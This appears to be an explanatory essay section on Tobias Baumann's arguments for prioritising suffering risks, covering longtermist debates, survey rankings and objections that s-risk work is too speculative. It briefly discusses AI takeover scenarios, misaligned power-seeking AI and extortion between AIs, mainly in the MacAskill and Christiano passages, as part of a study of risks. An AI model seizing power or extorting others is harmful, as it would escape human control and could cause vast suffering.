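Another reader doubted that wider moral concern would do much to prevent a terrible future run by AI. Designers who care little about animals might still build an AI that learns better values than theirs, while an arms race or a technical mistake might thwart even designers who care about every sentient being.

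But if engineers build an AI that satisfies human preferences, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, it would protect animals only as far as humans care about them. Wider moral concern could then make a large difference.

### Who has to give something up?

In a later forum discussion, one commenter observed that people focused on s-risks seem almost unanimous in calling for cooperation with those focused on extinction. The commenter had seen fewer such calls from the other side, but said they might not have been paying enough attention.

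One possible reason is that a smaller group has more to gain from a larger group's goodwill. In the 2020 question-and-answer session, Baumann said there was less money for work on s-risks because Open Philanthropy, then the biggest effective altruist grantmaker, didn't focus on them. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but he needed to persuade people who had less to gain from cooperation.

Another participant in the later discussion gave the example of a choice between two AIs. One is 90% safe against a takeover by something like a paperclip maximiser and would reduce artificial suffering by 30%. The other is only 75% safe but would reduce artificial suffering by 70%. Both groups might prefer either AI to a reckless design but disagree about which one to deploy. To choose, they would need some way of deciding how much safety to give up for less suffering.

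### Baumann's picture of a good outcome

In the 2020 session, Misha Yagudin asked what success would plausibly look like for suffering-focused altruists. Michael St Jules mentioned David Pearce's idea of using biotechnology to change sentient life so that it no longer suffers significantly. Baumann hoped, more modestly, for a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises that benefit everyone. Its members wouldn't all need to have suffering-focused values.

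Compromise could make up for limited moral concern. A reader of Anthis's post had argued that it may not matter much whether 10% or 100% of future people care about animals and digital minds, as long as groups can trade. If the majority loses little by protecting these beings, the minority can offer it something in return. Someone replied that the percentage could still matter a lot if the majority had to give up a lot to protect them or the minority didn't care very strongly.

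Baumann warned that suffering-focused people should perhaps not spend much effort imagining the best outcomes. He thought expected suffering may differ much more between the worst and middling futures than between the middling and best ones, so preventing the worst could matter more.

Earlier the same day, alongside his "false dichotomy" remark, he had urged people to look for ways to steer the future in "robustly positive directions". The two answers are compatible when the same work serves both goals. Preventing a global dictatorship, for example, removes some of the worst futures and improves many ordinary ones. But a fail-safe mechanism for AI might prevent terrible suffering while doing little to bring about a flourishing future. In these answers, Baumann doesn't say which kind of work should come first when people have to choose.

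### The later shift towards improving surviving futures

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on a closely related question. According to the week's *Discussion Thread*, users voted on whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds.

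This definition changed how people classified AI risk. One voter thought work on it was almost entirely about improving surviving futures, because even if an AI killed all humans, the AI itself would survive. Another found the definition so far from ordinary usage that they ignored it when voting. People could therefore agree about which work to do but vote differently.

Several voters gave suffering-focused reasons for preferring to improve the future. One, a negative utilitarian, saw nothing bad about extinction itself. Another suspected that reducing extinction risk does more harm than good, but was very unsure how much anyone can improve the long-term future. A voter who disagreed with them favoured preventing extinction because most moral frameworks recommend it, and had seen no other proposal for shaping the future with such wide support. If that is right, extinction prevention might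 have broader appeal than Baumann's priorities, even though some suffering-focused people can't accept it.

In a written symposium that week, whose five invited participants included Will MacAskill, one contributor argued that the wide appeal of preventing extinction is a reason to work on something else. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety measures. At that price, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to lower by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. The contributor expected concern about extinction to lead to more action as the risks became clearer, while work on improving the future would remain neglected.

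Others replied that agencies designed the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions, so it is weak evidence of what people would pay to avoid extinction. Another contributor described attempts to improve the future roughly as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Anthis had faced a similar objection seven years earlier.

A year later, Hutchinson (2026) tried to explain what she saw as a broader shift. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, posted on 19 May, she said that longtermists had very often focused on preventing human extinction a decade earlier, but now more often worked on risks such as extreme concentration of power.

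She gave three main reasons. AI alignment looks more promising than some people expected. AI is progressing slowly enough for some people to plan to seize control of it, but perhaps too quickly for governments to adapt. The US government is also in worse shape than she would have expected it to be when transformative AI arrived. She was still unsure how far to change her own priorities, partly because the effects of attempts to influence the distant future usually fade.

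MacAskill replied that there is less than a 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. He counts most AI takeovers as the second kind of event, since the AI would still go into space and humans would probably survive under it. So part of the apparent move away from focusing on extinction is a change in how people classify AI risk.

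He also shared a survey of 16 people from the Existential Security Summit that February. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, followed by misaligned power-seeking AI. AI's effects on reasoning, coordination and decision-making tied for third with governance after artificial general intelligence arrives, and biorisk came fifth.

These priorities are close to Baumann's concerns about dictatorship, AI safety and cooperation. But AI wellbeing and rights, which bears most directly on the possible suffering of artificial minds, ranked only seventh. MacAskill stressed that the sample was tiny and probably not representative.

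Matthew Rendall suggested in the comments that growing attention to s-risks might be one reason for the shift. Hutchinson doubted it, because longtermists had discussed s-risks for more than a decade and because she thought the strongest s-risk arguments concern AI alignment rather than humans with too much power. If she is right, many longtermists have moved closer to Baumann's priorities without coming to share more of his values. MacAskill estimated that AI safety still receives perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as work on preventing extreme concentration of human power.

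## Whether work on suffering risks is too speculative

Someone can share Baumann's values and still doubt that anyone alive today can do much about s-risks. Critics who call the work speculative may mean that the scenarios are far-fetched, that nobody can steer the far future, that later generations will be better placed to act, or that the case rests on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. These objections need different answers, and Baumann has answered some better than others.

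Baumann's fullest treatment of this question is "Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks", published on 21 October 2020. He breaks the case for prioritizing s-risks into three premises: longtermism, a suffering focus, and a worst-case focus, which is the claim that preventing the worst futures is the most effective way to reduce expected suffering. He treats each premise as a matter of degree and accepts a moderate version of all three. He concludes that further work on s-risks seems valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

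### Are the scenarios far-fetched?

In the FAQ, Baumann replies that anyone who dismisses s-risks has to be very confident that their probability is negligible. He doubts that anyone can be that confident, partly because an s-risk could come about in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of. If there were ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one happens would be almost 5%.

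The routes may not be independent, though. Many of them depend on artificial minds that can suffer, or on settlements in space, and if either proves impossible, several routes are ruled out at once. A commenter in the 2020 session mentioned that David Pearce had been sceptical about s-risks from digital minds and space colonisation. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so such doubts don't come only from people who care less about suffering.

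Baumann also considers the assumptions behind s-risks plausible. He points out that several popular theories of consciousness allow artificial sentience in principle. He asks readers to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job, and to say when the brain would stop feeling anything. But a scenario that depends on several plausible assumptions can still be unlikely. If four independent assumptions each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. And people may never build artificial sentience even if it is possible in principle. Baumann made this point in his 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he compared artificial sentience to underwater cities and declined to predict it either way.

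Baumann's best evidence is factory farming, where immense suffering was a side effect of producing cheap meat. He told the Sentience Institute that it would be surprising if our generation were the last to do something terribly wrong. Factory farming makes it credible that a future civilisation would cause suffering while pursuing something useful. It is much weaker evidence for s-risks that involve threats or sadism, and it doesn't establish whether the suffering would be astronomical in scale.

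Few people have estimated how likely s-risks are. Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), a mostly favourable review of *Avoiding the Worst*, reports that Baumann gives them a probability of at least one in a thousand. In Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Paul Christiano guessed that there is around a 1% chance that someone creates significant disvalue by carrying out threats, and found most other routes less worrying. By contrast, *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), an essay on Baumann's website, rates large-scale threats as very unlikely to materialise. These are all guesses, but people routinely insure against risks of one in a thousand.

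### How much suffering makes an s-risk?

The probability of an s-risk also depends on how much suffering counts as one. In the 2020 session, Pablo Stafforini asked how much s-risks vary in severity, and why Baumann singled them out instead of focusing on whichever risks involve the most suffering. Baumann agreed they can vary by many orders of magnitude, and said people often sweep this "under the rug" because the definition only sets a threshold. People had discussed changing the definition, but he saw no clear solution. He suggested it might be better to talk about reducing future suffering or preventing worst-case outcomes.

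Rozas makes a related complaint that the book defines s-risks too narrowly. Baumann's definition requires astronomical suffering on an unprecedented scale, so the rise of industrial animal farming would not count as an s-risk that came true. Rozas would include any future scenario that may cause substantial suffering.

A lower severity threshold makes s-risks more likely and easier to take seriously. It also weakens the argument for prioritizing them, which depends on the worst futures being vastly worse than everything else. In a footnote to the October 2020 essay, Baumann sets an intermediate threshold, requiring only that the scenarios be plausible enough and significantly worse in expectation than, for example, wild animal suffering on Earth.

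Rozas also objects to adding up suffering across individuals. Suppose a civilisation fills the universe with people whose lives are wonderful except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort. With enough people, the total suffering would be astronomical, so a future that most people would welcome would count as a serious s-risk. One could instead look at average wellbeing or count only lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but Rozas accepts that these approaches also have unpalatable implications. A suffering-focused person could deal with the example by counting only severe suffering, but they would then have to say how severe it must be to count.

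### Influencing a very large future

Baumann regards uncertainty as the main argument against longtermism. Forecasts get less reliable further into the future, later decision-makers can undo what people do now, and nobody will find out in time whether their efforts worked.

He argues that a larger future dilutes each person's influence, which would be a problem even for someone who could predict the future well. If a future held a thousand times as many people, all with an equal share in shaping it, each would have a thousandth of the influence, which would cancel out the higher stakes.

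Lock-in changes this calculation because people born afterwards have no influence over the values that were locked in. If 10 billion people settle the values of a civilisation that will hold 10 trillion, each of them has about a thousand times the influence that equal shares would give them. Baumann adds that we could have unusual influence even without a single decisive event, because we can influence our successors without being influenced by them, and because everyone who might shape the beginnings of an interstellar civilisation currently lives on one planet.

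This shows how people today could have unusual influence, but Baumann isn't sure that they do. In 2021 he called himself quite agnostic about lock-in. He was unsure whether 2021 was more pivotal than 1800 or even 1000, and doubted that some periods had been a thousand times more important than others. He suggested that someone in the year 1000 could have written the first arguments against discriminating between species, and might have had a large impact because nobody else was doing it. These doubts explain why he accepted longtermism only to about 80%.

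Baumann has also disputed the idea that long-term effects are as unpredictable as a coin toss. In the 2023 interview, he gave the example of Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law. They could reasonably have expected their ideas to do good for a long time, and they were right. But we remember those philosophers because their ideas prevailed. Earlier in the interview, Baumann said that Jesus's contemporaries probably saw him as one preacher among many. These examples are good evidence that people can have lasting influence, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict who will have it.

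The interviewer suggested working on present problems first, since people learn fastest when they can see the results of their work. Baumann agreed that the lack of feedback is a major problem for all longtermist work, though he doubted that short-term work would supply the right kind. Campaigners for an animal welfare law will find out whether it passes, but they will learn little from that about how to reduce suffering centuries from now. He added that short-term work also has uncertain effects, especially on wild animals, which make up the vast majority of sentient beings.

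As a compromise, Baumann suggests trying to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now and hoping that the improvements carry over. This shortens the forecast and favours the broad improvements in "Common ground for longtermists". Vinding defends a similar idea in an essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), arguing, as its title states, that radical uncertainty about outcomes need not mean similar uncertainty about strategies. A chess player can't foresee the position thirty moves ahead but still has good reason to protect the king. However, the comparison overstates how well longtermists can judge strategies, because chess players have learned from millions of finished games and longtermists have no similar record.

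### Leaving it to later generations

People who live closer in time to an s-risk will know more about it. Baumann grants this in the FAQ, but replies that they may be too late if society is already on course for a bad outcome, and that they may not care enough. He adds that they will be better placed partly because they can build on earlier research, which someone has to do.

The worry that future people may not care is the most persuasive of these, at least for some s-risks. In the October 2020 essay, Baumann distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone, such as a future in which population growth keeps people at subsistence level, from outcomes that trouble only the minority who care strongly about animals or artificial minds. Future people have strong reason to prevent the first kind without our help, but they might never try to prevent the second unless someone has persuaded them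 to care.

Baumann mostly wants people today to build capacity, which means getting more people to take s-risks seriously and learning more about the subject. He also considers saving and investing money for later a robust strategy. This concedes a good deal to the objection, because investing makes sense only if later altruists will have better opportunities to spend the money. Capacity also does no good until someone uses it, so no s-risks will be prevented if every generation only prepares the next one.

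How well these replies work depends on timing. If lock-in is centuries away, capacity building has time to work, but there is also more time for something to undo it. Baumann argues in the FAQ that if smarter-than-human AI is likely enough this century, people today may already be in a unique position to influence the future. Recent AI forecasts strengthen that argument for direct work, but if they are right, there is also less time for a movement to grow or for investments to pay off.

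### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

In a thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to torture a trillion beings unless you hand over your wallet. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if you multiply even a tiny chance by a trillion victims, you may conclude that you should pay, and the stranger can always name a larger number. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Reasoning is called Pascalian when the size of a possible outcome outweighs any doubt about whether it will happen.

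Baumann admits that there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling victim to such reasoning. The worry arises because his argument for a worst-case focus compares three possible futures, a model he adapted from earlier suffering-focused work. With invented amounts of suffering, they might look like this:

| Future | Suffering |
|---|---|
| Best: no severe suffering | 0 |
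| Middle: about as much suffering as now | 1 |
| Worst: an s-risk happens | 1,000,000 |

One project moves 0.01 percentage points of probability from the worst future to the middle one, which prevents about 100 units of expected suffering. Another moves 10 percentage points from the middle future to the best one, which prevents only 0.1 units. The first project prevents about a thousand times as much expected suffering, even though it shifts only a thousandth as much probability.

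The advantage disappears if the first project shifts the probability by less than about one in ten million. The result also depends on the made-up figure of a million units of suffering in the worst future. If that future had only 1,000 units, the two projects would be about equally good. So people can't use the model to justify focusing on the worst futures until they have some idea of how bad those futures are and how much they can do about them.

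*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* replaces the three futures with a continuous range. If future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well people cooperate and what they value, it will roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which most outcomes are fairly mild and a few are extremely bad. The parameter σ sets how extreme the bad ones get. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, is close to 0 if all futures contain similar amounts of suffering and close to 1 if a few contain nearly all of it.

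| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% |

Nobody knows the right value of σ. If it is 2, the worst 1% of futures would deserve a great deal of attention, but most expected suffering would lie in other futures. The essay draws comparisons with more familiar harms. A few wars cause a large share of war deaths, so it makes some sense to concentrate on preventing the worst ones. Police forces spend a lot on the worst crimes but don't ignore the rest. The essay recommends devoting a significant share of resources to worst cases and the remainder to other outcomes. Baumann's October 2020 essay likewise supports "a moderate, but not an exclusive focus on worst-case scenarios".

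Rozas argues that Baumann's book overlooks the problem of fanaticism. Under a fanatical theory, we should prioritize an s-risk however improbable it is, as long as the harm would be great enough. Rozas thinks Baumann endorses this, which doesn't fit the 2023 interview, where Baumann agreed that there was a risk of fanaticism and said people should take speculative ideas seriously "but also not too seriously". But Baumann has never said how small a probability has to be before we may ignore it, and Rozas admits that nobody has a good replacement for expected value theory. Rozas suggests that people who reject fanaticism could work on s-risks that are less severe but more likely.

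Baumann's minimum of one in a thousand doesn't fully answer the charge that this work is too speculative. For someone choosing a career, the relevant probability is that of their own work preventing an s-risk. If the risk is one in a thousand and a career removes a ten-thousandth of it, that probability is one in ten million, which is the break-even point in the three-futures model.

Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that, under some probability distributions over the future's total value, we couldn't use expected value theory to compare any of the options we ever face, or even to conclude that an option is as good as an identical one. This would be a problem for anyone who uses expected value to choose between longtermist projects, including those who prioritize preventing extinction.

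### Christiano's doubts about tractability

A participant in the 2020 session asked Baumann for the most likely reason that s-risks are not worth working on. Setting aside disagreements about values, he answered that s-risks may be too unlikely, or too far in the future for anyone to do anything about them yet. He didn't believe either at the time, but said he might eventually change his mind.

Jonas Vollmer added that Paul Christiano had discussed the question and thought s-risks less tractable than AI alignment, though he had also been somewhat enthusiastic about people working on them. Christiano himself was more hedged, telling Wiblin and Harris that the two problems seemed to be "in the same ballpark", with s-risks perhaps harder. He said alignment researchers have a clear picture of what could go wrong, whereas s-risks present "quite a fuzzy kind of difficulty". He cared about how few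 people work on a problem only because that can make progress easier, and he didn't think it had made s-risks easier than alignment.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano roughly estimated how much one extra person could reduce AI risk. He supposed that understanding the problem much better might cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and that one more person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction, or about one in 20,000. By the same reasoning, halving the risk from threats, which he guessed was 1%, would remove half a percentage point, and a thousandth of that is one in 200,000. That is still 50 times the break-even point in the three-futures model, if the threats would lead to the model's worst future. But people understand s-risks less well than AI risk, and one person's contribution could easily be 50 times smaller.

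Christiano and Wiblin also discussed a specific proposal that Baumann had written about under the name "surrogate goals". Suppose an AI cares about preventing suffering, so a rival can extort it by threatening to cause some. Its designers could make it care even more about something harmless, such as preventing flying horses from existing. The rival would then threaten to create flying horses instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

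Christiano said the idea had seemed crazy to him at first but now seemed plausible. He found it incredibly complicated to work out whether it would succeed, and thought it would be easier to make progress on keeping people out of situations where they threaten each other.

### More concrete targets

Researchers can avoid relying on one scenario by looking for risk factors, conditions that make many s-risks more likely. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares this to medicine, where people can improve their health without knowing which disease they would otherwise have had. Risk factors for s-risks, like those for disease, probably make each other worse, so the worst outcomes would occur where several coincide. For example, if intense conflict, cruel leaders and indifference to artificial minds each multiplied expected suffering by ten, all three together would multiply it by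 a thousand, and removing any one of them would prevent 90% of the suffering.

Focusing on risk factors gives people something to work on now, though they still need evidence that a risk factor leads to s-risks and that their work reduces it. It also helps counter a bias from the field's early days. Some early researchers started from the thought that an s-risk would be overwhelmingly bad and then looked for ways one could happen, and people who search this way tend to overestimate how likely the scenarios they find are.

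Researchers who work on AI alignment may be better placed to find more direct interventions. People have mostly come to work on s-risks because of their values, whereas many of the most promising interventions require understanding how developers build and train AI systems. An AI with stable goals will pursue them in many circumstances, so whoever shapes its goals can influence the future without predicting those circumstances in detail. Alignment researchers could try to prevent AI systems from developing spiteful motives, for instance, or design the systems' goals so that a small error can't turn them into the opposite of what people want.

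A suffering-focused researcher who made this case on the Effective Altruism Forum admitted that it might still be too early, because nobody knew what transformative AI would look like. Alignment researchers can't assume that their ordinary work covers s-risks, since a near miss in alignment could be worse than a complete failure. 80,000 Hours lists s-risks as an emerging priority, separately from core problems such as loss of control over AI.

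In October 2020, Baumann thought research on suffering risks suited the few people who are good at abstract reasoning across many disciplines and have a strong drive to reduce suffering. An alignment researcher may know how to change an AI's goals, but someone still has to work out which goals would be dangerous in a conflict between AIs that don't exist yet.
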